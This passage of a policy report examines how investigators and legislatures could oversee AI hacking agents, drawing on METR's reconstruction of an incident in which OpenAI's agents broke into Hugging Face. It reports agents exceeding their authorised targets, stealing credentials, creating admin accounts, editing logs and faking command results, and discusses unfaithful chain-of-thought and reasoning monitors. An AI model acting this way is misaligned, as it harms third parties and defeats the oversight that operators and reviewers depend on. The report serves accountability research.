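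Storing a log separately helps protect it from the agent whose actions it records. Some of OpenAI's agents edited the log files in their own containers, but a different mechanism recorded the transcripts that METR read, so the edits did not affect them. This protection works only if the agent can't break into the separate storage. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

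A digital signature ties an approval to a person. The official signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact text. The signature proves that someone used the official's key to approve this version of the package, but not that the official read it, understood it or was holding the key at the time. Locking the key in a personal device that also requires a fingerprint makes the key harder to steal or share.

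Someone trustworthy must also confirm who each key belongs to. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, OpenAI's agents invented a signature scheme. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but nothing outside the scheme established who had first claimed a name. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

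Each agent run should have its own credential, linked to the operator who started the run and to the model and instructions used. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the service that the agents misused, so that credential alone could not show which agent had done what. If an agent copies itself, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's software to do, each copy needs a new credential linked to the agent it was copied from. Even then, the log proves only which credential was used, because agents can steal credentials or create new ones. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

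### Why running the agent again may not settle the matter

With an ordinary program, an investigator can often reproduce a fault by running the same code on the same data. An agent may act differently the second time, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Their output may still vary with this randomness turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. The cause was tiny rounding differences that depended on how many other requests the computer was handling. They removed the differences by rewriting part of the software, which made it slower.

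Running an agent again is unlikely to reproduce a long operation exactly, because small differences add up. If an agent makes 500 choices and has a 99 percent chance of repeating each one, it has less than a 1 percent chance of repeating them all. The target may also have changed if its owner fixed the flaw or moved the server. The model may be unavailable too. METR could not query the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

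A command should store every output of the model and every reply the model received. An investigator can then step through the operation without running the model again, but this only replays the log and can't expose a false entry.

Reruns can still show what an agent tends to do. Suppose investigators rebuild the clinic case on a test network and start the agent 1,000 times from the moment the server refuses its connection. If it breaks into the hosting company in 300 of the runs, the command should have found the danger in testing. If it does so only once, the accident was much harder to foresee. The reruns can't prove what happened in the real operation, but they can help investigators judge whether the people who deployed the agent were careless.

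### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

Investigators also want to know why an agent acted. In The Cipher Brief, Joey Gagnard advises Pentagon buyers to reject agents whose reasoning is difficult to audit, and says the software "must log why it chose one course of action over another". Current models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they act. This text is easy to record and appears to give the model's reasons, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

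In 2025, Chen and colleagues slipped suggested answers into questions and, when a model adopted one, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the suggestion. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate below 20 percent for reasoning models, apparently drawing on the same experiments. In another example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a normal-looking calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed it had started from the 4 and worked backwards.

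With rates like these, an investigator can conclude little when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a certain message influenced an agent, and that the agent mentions such an influence 25 percent of the time when it is real and never when it isn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention the message, the chance that it influenced the agent falls only to 43 percent.

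Those two models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions are very different from hacking. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it. An agent probably needs written reasoning to plan a route through an unfamiliar network, but it may not need it for the simpler choice of whether to continue after reaching a stranger's machine, which is the choice an investigator would most like to understand. The same paper notes that a model can keep writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

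*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that the faithfulness of models' reasoning varies sharply between model families. In that evidence, models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than others, but some seem faithful while leaving out key factors. A command that changes its model therefore can't assume that the new model's reasoning is as good a guide as the old one's.

Written reasoning was nonetheless very informative in the OpenAI case. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for agents that had altered their reasoning to fool the grader and found none, even though many were trying to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring can work even if many agents don't mention a break-in, because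 a single agent that writes openly about it is enough to trigger an alert.

An admission like the one about the target server should count as stronger evidence than an innocent explanation, because it shows that the information needed to recognise the limit was available to the agent and appeared in its output. An agent that wrote "this machine is part of the approved route" might have been mistaken, or might have produced a justification for something it would have done anyway. Investigators should check both kinds of statement against the commands and the gateway's record. Neither kind shows what the operator knew, unless the log shows that the statement was on the operator's screen.

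### How METR reconstructed the OpenAI incident

METR's investigation is the most detailed public attempt to reconstruct what a large group of agents did. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and from transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The message board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

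The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

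OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact command behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board, with the rest lost mainly because containers had reset or transcripts had ended early. METR learned that agents had successfully faked command results only after this third delivery, so an investigation that had accepted the first selection would have missed it.

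The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so METR estimated the times from timestamps that happened to appear in them, for example in a reply from a website. It tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. The typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of five minutes would be serious in the clinic case, where the operator had less than five minutes to act. Recording the time of every command would have made these estimates unnecessary.

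There was too much material for anyone to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and checked some of the results by hand. The search used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

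GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of data. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed the model lying. A military investigator could reduce this risk by using another developer's model and by planting known incidents in the log to see how many the model finds.

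METR could still trace stolen credentials from the agent that found them to the agents that used them, and identify which agents had coordinated the attack. It found that only three to six agents had considered alerting a person and that none did, which is a strong reason not to rely on agents to report their own breaches.

METR could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened after 13 July. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions and excluded the rest, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company also set the period under review. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that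 OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, were harsher. Some readers argued that an investigation could not be independent when OpenAI controlled access, scope and redactions. Another pointed out that the company had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. Both points are fair, since the extra visits made the findings much more reliable but each one needed the company's permission.

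The tracing test would work for state hacking too. Investigators could take 100 events from the hosting company's records and look for each one in the command's log. But they would need the victim's help, so they would have to admit to the operation or find a go-between.

### A log worth stealing

OpenAI could keep detailed records because it thought it was running a test. For a state hacking unit, a complete log is dangerous because it lists the targets, the secret flaws, the tools and the people who approved their use. A foreign intelligence service that stole the log could close every route into its own networks and identify the officials. State hacking secrets have leaked before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the makers of NotPetya used one of them.

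Records left on a target are riskier still. Symantec used Stuxnet's record of its own spread to trace it back to its first victims. Traces also connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server, and the company had then replaced two of those credentials. Hacking units work hard to avoid leaving such clues, and the Army's wish for ECHOTRIBBLE agents that report little and destroy themselves is consistent with this. Avoiding these clues would also remove the evidence an investigator needs.

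Part of this conflict has a technical solution. The agent can encrypt each entry with a key that locks but cannot unlock, so that anyone who captures the agent can't read its earlier entries. The command can store officials' names separately from the log and divide the unlocking key between two offices. It can also give an outside body only the entries' hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the operation if each entry includes a long random number. If that body later gains the right to see the log, it can use the hashes to check that the command has handed over the original. One standard 32-byte hash an hour adds up to about 5 kilobytes a week, so even a hidden agent might be able to send them.

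Any signal an agent sends can reveal it, and an agent in an air-gapped network can't send one. If the agent then deletes itself, the command will have a record of the agent it deployed but not of what the agent did afterward. The approving official should know this before signing. A unit that can't produce a log it was supposed to return should have to explain why, because otherwise losing the log would be an easy way to avoid blame.

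### Standards and the House pilot

Civilian standards for agent logs are at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked in a paper how to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and link those actions to a person's authorisation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has been developing common names for fields such as the model and the tool an agent used. The EU's AI Act includes a duty for high-risk systems to log events automatically, but exempts military and national security uses. These efforts could supply a format for military logs, but they wouldn't oblige a hacking unit to keep them.

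METR wants AI companies to log serious misbehaviour by agents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some members of the US House of Representatives have proposed something similar for the military in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, prepared for the House Armed Services Committee in early June 2026. Ro Khanna's amendment would add worrying behaviour "related to AI control" to an existing programme for reporting AI incidents. Sara Jacobs's amendment calls for procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible when an AI system is involved in the use of force. It might not apply to the clinic case, which may not have involved force.

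The same package contains a proposal by Ronny Jackson for a pilot on "authentication and attribution of human authorization for consequential actions". It would let the Secretary of Defense test commercial products that help prove that a particular person authorised an action. The products would have to strengthen access controls for computer systems and buildings, and work without special hardware. If the Secretary chose to run the pilot, it would have to start within 180 days of the bill becoming law and end within a year of starting. A report to Congress would be due by 1 March 2028.

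The text doesn't mention AI or define a consequential action. The package shows the amendment as its sponsor offered it but doesn't show whether the committee adopted it, and as of early December there was no sign that the amendment had become law. Even if it becomes law, the Secretary may decide not to run the pilot.

Better proof of authorisation would help if an official denied having signed a package, or if an agent had forged an approval. In the clinic case, it would confirm entries 1 and 2 of the log, which nobody disputes. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, its commands and the gateway's record to explain entry 4, and the pilot covers none of these.

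## Whether oversight bodies can review agent operations

A complete log would let an outsider work out what happened to the clinic, but most records of state hacking never leave the government. Victims rarely know whom to sue, so outside scrutiny comes mainly from legislative committees, inspectors and commissioners who work largely in secret. To review an agent's work, these bodies need legal access to the records, timely notice, and reports that each cover a single operation or deployment rather than a whole quarter. They also need staff who can understand the records and the power to act on what they find.

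| Body | Access to secret records | When it learns of an operation | What a report covers | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence committees | Yes | Usually afterwards | A quarter, or one sensitive operation | Money, legislation, subpoenas |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Normally before a covert action | One presidential finding | Money, legislation, subpoenas |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Yes, unless the Secretary of Defense blocks it | When it decides to look or receives a complaint | Whatever it chooses to examine | Recommendations |
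| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes, with limits on operational matters | Mostly after an operation ends | A subject or a past event | Reports, which the Prime Minister can redact |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes | At inspections, or when a warrant needs a judge's approval | One authorisation or a sample of them | Judges can refuse some warrants |

### What Congress hears about hacking operations

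The American defence committees get most of their information from the quarterly briefing. Section 484 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires it to cover "all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace". The briefers are the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or people from their offices. They describe the operations command by command and also cover legal issues, new delegations of presidential authority and the readiness of the cyber forces. They provide a classified summary sheet, called a "placemat", and an unclassified memorandum.

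The briefers do not have to say which operations used AI agents or report when an agent strayed. They also have little time for each operation. Cyber Command ran 8,000 missions in 2025, an average of 2,000 a quarter, so a three-hour briefing would leave about five seconds for each. Many of those missions may not need reporting, but even if only 200 did, each would get less than a minute.

Section 395 of the U.S. Code is more useful for reviewing a single operation. It requires the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after the operation. An operation counts as sensitive only if it meets all of these conditions:

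- The armed forces carry it out.
- It is meant to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including the country's armed forces and proxy forces.
- The United States is not in hostilities with that target, or has not publicly acknowledged that it is.
- The operation has a medium or high rating for collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unintended detection. Alternatively, its actual collateral effects are medium or high, or the Secretary considers notice appropriate.

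Like the rule on reporting cyber weapons, this one exempts covert action and some training exercises. It also appears to leave out operations that only collect information, because they are not meant to affect the target.

If the hacking group in the clinic case were ordinary criminals, section 395 would require no notice, however much damage the agent did. If the group were a foreign state's proxy force, the operation might still have had low ratings beforehand, since the package listed only one rented server. The loss of the clinic's records could then make the operation sensitive, but only if someone rated the actual harm as medium or high. That person would have to know about the clinic, which did not appear in the agent's log. The separate 48-hour rule on cyber weapons might apply if the department treated the agent as a weapon.

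Covert action has stricter rules. It means activity intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, excluding traditional military activities and operations whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the President to first make a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours.

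The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the President can show it only to eight congressional leaders, but within 180 days must either justify that restriction again or let the full committees see it. If the President gives no prior notice at all, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

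A finding cannot authorise past actions, so if an agent took a step that the finding did not cover, the President could not approve it afterwards. The President must also report significant changes to a covert action and significant new undertakings under an existing finding. Factors in judging significance include a risk to life and the diplomatic damage that disclosure could cause. This duty is the closest American law comes to a reporting rule for an operation that changes as it runs. But it works only if officials know about the change, and an agent could enter a third country's network without anyone noticing.

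Even prior notice does not give Congress a veto. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* states that its reporting rules do not require the intelligence committees' approval. Members who object can complain to the President, cut funding or try to change the law, but all of these are slow compared with how fast an agent acts.

### What counts as one operation

An agent can run for weeks, so the meaning of "operation" determines when the 48 hours begin. Suppose Cyber Command launches an agent against a hostile state's hacking infrastructure on 5 January. The agent runs for six weeks, enters 300 machines and disables 12, including one on 9 January that also handles a hospital's bookings. Assume the other conditions in section 395 are met.

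| What counts as one operation | Number of notices | Deadline for reporting the hospital outage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's whole run | 1 | 18 February |
| Each machine it disables | 12 | 11 January |
| Each machine it enters | Up to 300 | 11 January |

The statute does not settle which reading is right, because its definition is circular. It defines a sensitive operation as an "action" and then lists offensive and defensive cyber operations as the possible actions. A command that wanted to send fewer notices would treat the whole run as one operation, and the committees would then hear about the hospital 40 days after the outage. Sending 300 separate notices instead would be no better, because nobody would read them all.

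A sensible rule would require one notice when an official authorises the deployment, and another whenever the agent exceeds its scope, harms an outsider or needs more time. The 48 hours would start when the command learned of the event, or should have learned of it from the log. The department could adopt much of this without new legislation, because Section 395 requires the Secretary to write procedures for complying with it and to give the committees 14 days' notice of any change to them.

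### Inspectors and commissioners

An inspector general investigates a department from within but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. Inspectors general can ask for the log of an agent's whole run without waiting for a notice, and an operator who saw something wrong can complain to them directly. Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit or investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the Secretary thinks national security requires it. The inspector general must then report the Secretary's decision to Congress.

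Inspectors general are also less independent than they were. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose inspectors examine the intelligence agencies' files on individual operations. Many hacking warrants need approval from one of the commissioner's judges as well as a minister. Section 7 authorisations, which protect the agencies' hackers from liability for acts abroad, do not need a judge's approval, so the inspectors review them afterwards.

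The commissioner must tell a person about a serious error that harmed them if disclosure is in the public interest. The American committees have no comparable duty. The commissioner's duty could help a clinic that GCHQ had harmed, but the need for secrecy might outweigh the clinic's interest in knowing. There might also be no "error" to report if the minister had authorised the whole operation, including the agent's detour.

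Parliament has a separate Intelligence and Security Committee of nine members. Its remit includes the National Cyber Force, a joint hacking unit of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. The House of Commons Defence Committee also oversees the ministry, but it has no statutory right to see secret operational records.

### Whether legislatures can learn of a live deployment

Malik and colleagues compared legislative committees in six countries on statutory access to secret material, the power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have both the access and the closed sessions. They concluded that at most one committee could lawfully receive notice of a particular deployment that was running or about to run.

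| Committee | Obstacle, according to the paper |
|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It cannot consider a matter that is part of an ongoing operation |
| Australian intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
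| German intelligence panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to secret briefings |

Malik and colleagues explain this pattern as a bargain in which governments gave legislators access to secrets on condition that they would not second-guess operations in progress. To check their own ratings, the researchers had a language model rate the same laws in three separate sessions. The model gave the same rating in all three sessions in 30 of 36 cases, and each time it rated only the American committees as able to receive the notice. But its ratings exactly matched the researchers' in only 53 percent of cases. Three sessions with one model may also repeat the same mistakes, and Malik and colleagues accept that they are no substitute for a second human rater.

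The British result is too strict, because the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operational matter if the Prime Minister asks it to or the government volunteers the information. The committee could therefore lawfully receive notice of a live deployment, although it could not demand that notice. The paper also compares only legislatures, leaving out commissioners and inspectors, who can often see the records of individual operations.

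Its account of American military reporting has a larger gap. The paper contrasts the quarterly cyber briefings with the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, which requires written notice of certain other military operations within 48 hours. It concludes that Congress never sees a record of a single cyber deployment. It does not mention section 395, which sets the same deadline for sensitive cyber operations, or section 396 on cyber weapons, even though section 394, which the paper cites, refers to the reporting that section 395 requires.

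The claim that Congress learns about a whole quarter of hacking in one briefing is therefore wrong for sensitive operations. But Section 395 notices come after the operation and cover only some targets, so the defence committees still have no general right to be told about a military agent before or while it runs.

The paper's historical cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. It calls Volt Typhoon its "most AI-intensive case" and describes the campaign's movement through American networks as "AI-driven". It cites an American government advisory for this, but the advisory describes hackers using stolen accounts and tools already on their victims' computers. Microsoft, which exposed the campaign in 2023, described "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning that people typed the commands. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that hackers can hide for years, but not that an AI agent ran the operation.

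The paper also states that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet before it was used. This claim is hard to verify because any notice to a committee would have been secret.

### The 72-hour proposal

Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising any offensive system that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Governments would describe the target scope and foreseeable collateral effects, and confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee would not receive the underlying evidence, but it could question the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment and could publish a redacted summary.

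The proposal borrows from Canada, where a minister can block a parliamentary committee's review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity ends. Under the 72-hour rule, a minister could also delay the committee's review, but not the notice.

The paper answers several objections:

- **Secrecy:** Governments may fear leaks. The paper replies that committees already hear secret evidence in closed sessions and that the notice would contain only conclusions.
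- **Defence:** Reporting duties might discourage governments from using AI to protect their networks. The proposal therefore excludes purely defensive tools.
- **Evasion:** If the duty depended on an internal finding about who was in command, a government could avoid it by never making the finding. The paper admits that this is a real weakness and wants the duty to begin with the authorisation itself.
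- **Empty paperwork:** Officials could send a notice that reveals nothing. The paper expects questioning to expose this, because a false story is harder to maintain in an interview than on paper.

The reply about paperwork assumes that legislators will do the questioning. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm, because regular inspections take more of their time. Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice about one deployment will make the work manageable, but they know of no direct test of this.

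The 72-hour deadline is also long for an agent. An agent that takes 120 actions an hour would take 8,640 in that time, so the notice might arrive after the operation had finished. The notice would be more useful for an agent that stays in a network for months. In the clinic case, officials could have argued that no notice was due, because the package listed only a hacking group's server and nobody foresaw any effect on civilian infrastructure.

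The exclusion for defensive tools would create another gap, because a government could describe an automatic attack on a foreign machine as defensive. Section 395 already covers defensive operations. The paper suggests amending the quarterly briefing rule, but amending section 395 would be simpler because it deals with individual operations. Congress could extend it to criminal targets and require notice when an official authorises an agent, instead of only after the operation.

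### Who would read the logs

Reviewers are few compared with the people they oversee. Cyber Command's main operating force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people when it became fully operational in 2018. The British commissioner's office expected to have around 70 people when it opened in 2017, including about 15 judges and almost 50 officials. A panel of scientific experts advises it on technology. Parliament's intelligence committee warned in 2025 that it lacked the resources to do its job. The Pentagon's inspector general has more than 1,500 staff, but they also audit many other areas, including ammunition and military housing. These totals don't show how many reviewers could understand an agent's log.

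An agent that takes 120 actions an hour for six weeks produces 120,960 log entries. Reading them at five seconds each would take one person 168 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reading the logs of 50 such agents would take that person more than four years.

Reviewers can make the most important check without AI, by searching the log for machines not listed in the package. That search would find the detour through the hosting company in seconds, provided the log recorded the machine correctly. An AI tool would be more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether an agent treated another agent's message as an official's approval. If the tool wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless entries, a reviewer would have about 1,200 false alarms to check, which would take 20 hours at a minute each.

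Finding what the tool missed is harder. If the reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged entries and finds nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged entries are bad, but 1 percent would still be almost 1,200 entries. A random sample can reveal something an agent does often, but it will probably miss a single break-in.

METR found errors when it had an AI model read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, so an oversight body has good reason to choose and test its own tool. If the hacking unit supplied and configured the tool, the unit would be choosing what its reviewers saw. The oversight body would also need secure computers to run the tool.

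Some expertise may come from inside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new team that must write standards and testing procedures for the department's AI models. Committee staff could use the team's results to ask better questions, but the team works for the Secretary of Defense.

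### The 2026 bills on reporting AI incidents

Section 1501 of the House defence bill would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, incidents include unintended harm, near misses that could have caused significant harm, and AI systems operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". The clinic accident would probably qualify as unintended harm even though the package set no limit on routes.

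Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors could report incidents in good faith without retaliation. A designated official would receive the reports, and the programme would need a way to share the relevant logs. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to write a plan to fix the problem and check that the fix was in place before using the system again, which could prevent a second clinic accident. But Congress would receive only an annual report from 2027 to 2031, with numbers, trends and recommendations, so members might never learn about a particular incident.

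The full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Section 1501 may have changed since the May draft. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. As of early December, there was no sign that the two chambers had agreed on a final text.

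The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656), a U.S. Senate bill, would give Congress more information. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It is not known to have advanced since.

The bill would treat AI that supports cyber operations as "high-consequence" if the operations are likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official would have to approve such AI after testing and legal review. The department would then have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using it, and would have to name the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after first use. But the department would have to give notice only for the first deployment of a "category" of AI, so after reporting a category of hacking agents, it could run hundreds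 of operations with them without sending this notice again.

The bill would also require the department to notify the committees within seven days of discovering an incident or receiving a contractor's first report of one. Contractors would have up to seven days to report worrying model behaviour, so Congress might hear about it two weeks after the contractor did. The definition of an incident includes "unauthorized autonomous action", which could cover an agent that breaks into a third party's computer.

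But worrying behaviour is reportable only if nobody had "previously disclosed" it to the department. If a supplier had already warned that its agent sometimes leaves its approved targets, the department could argue that later break-ins were not reportable, and Congress would then hear least about the failures the department already expected.

A newer Senate bill, proposed in October, would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors may not see what happens on a classified network, so the unit that runs the agent should have its own duty to report. Congress could combine section 1501's broad definition of an incident with Gillibrand's seven-day deadline, and require a report each time an agent goes outside its scope, even if it has done so before.
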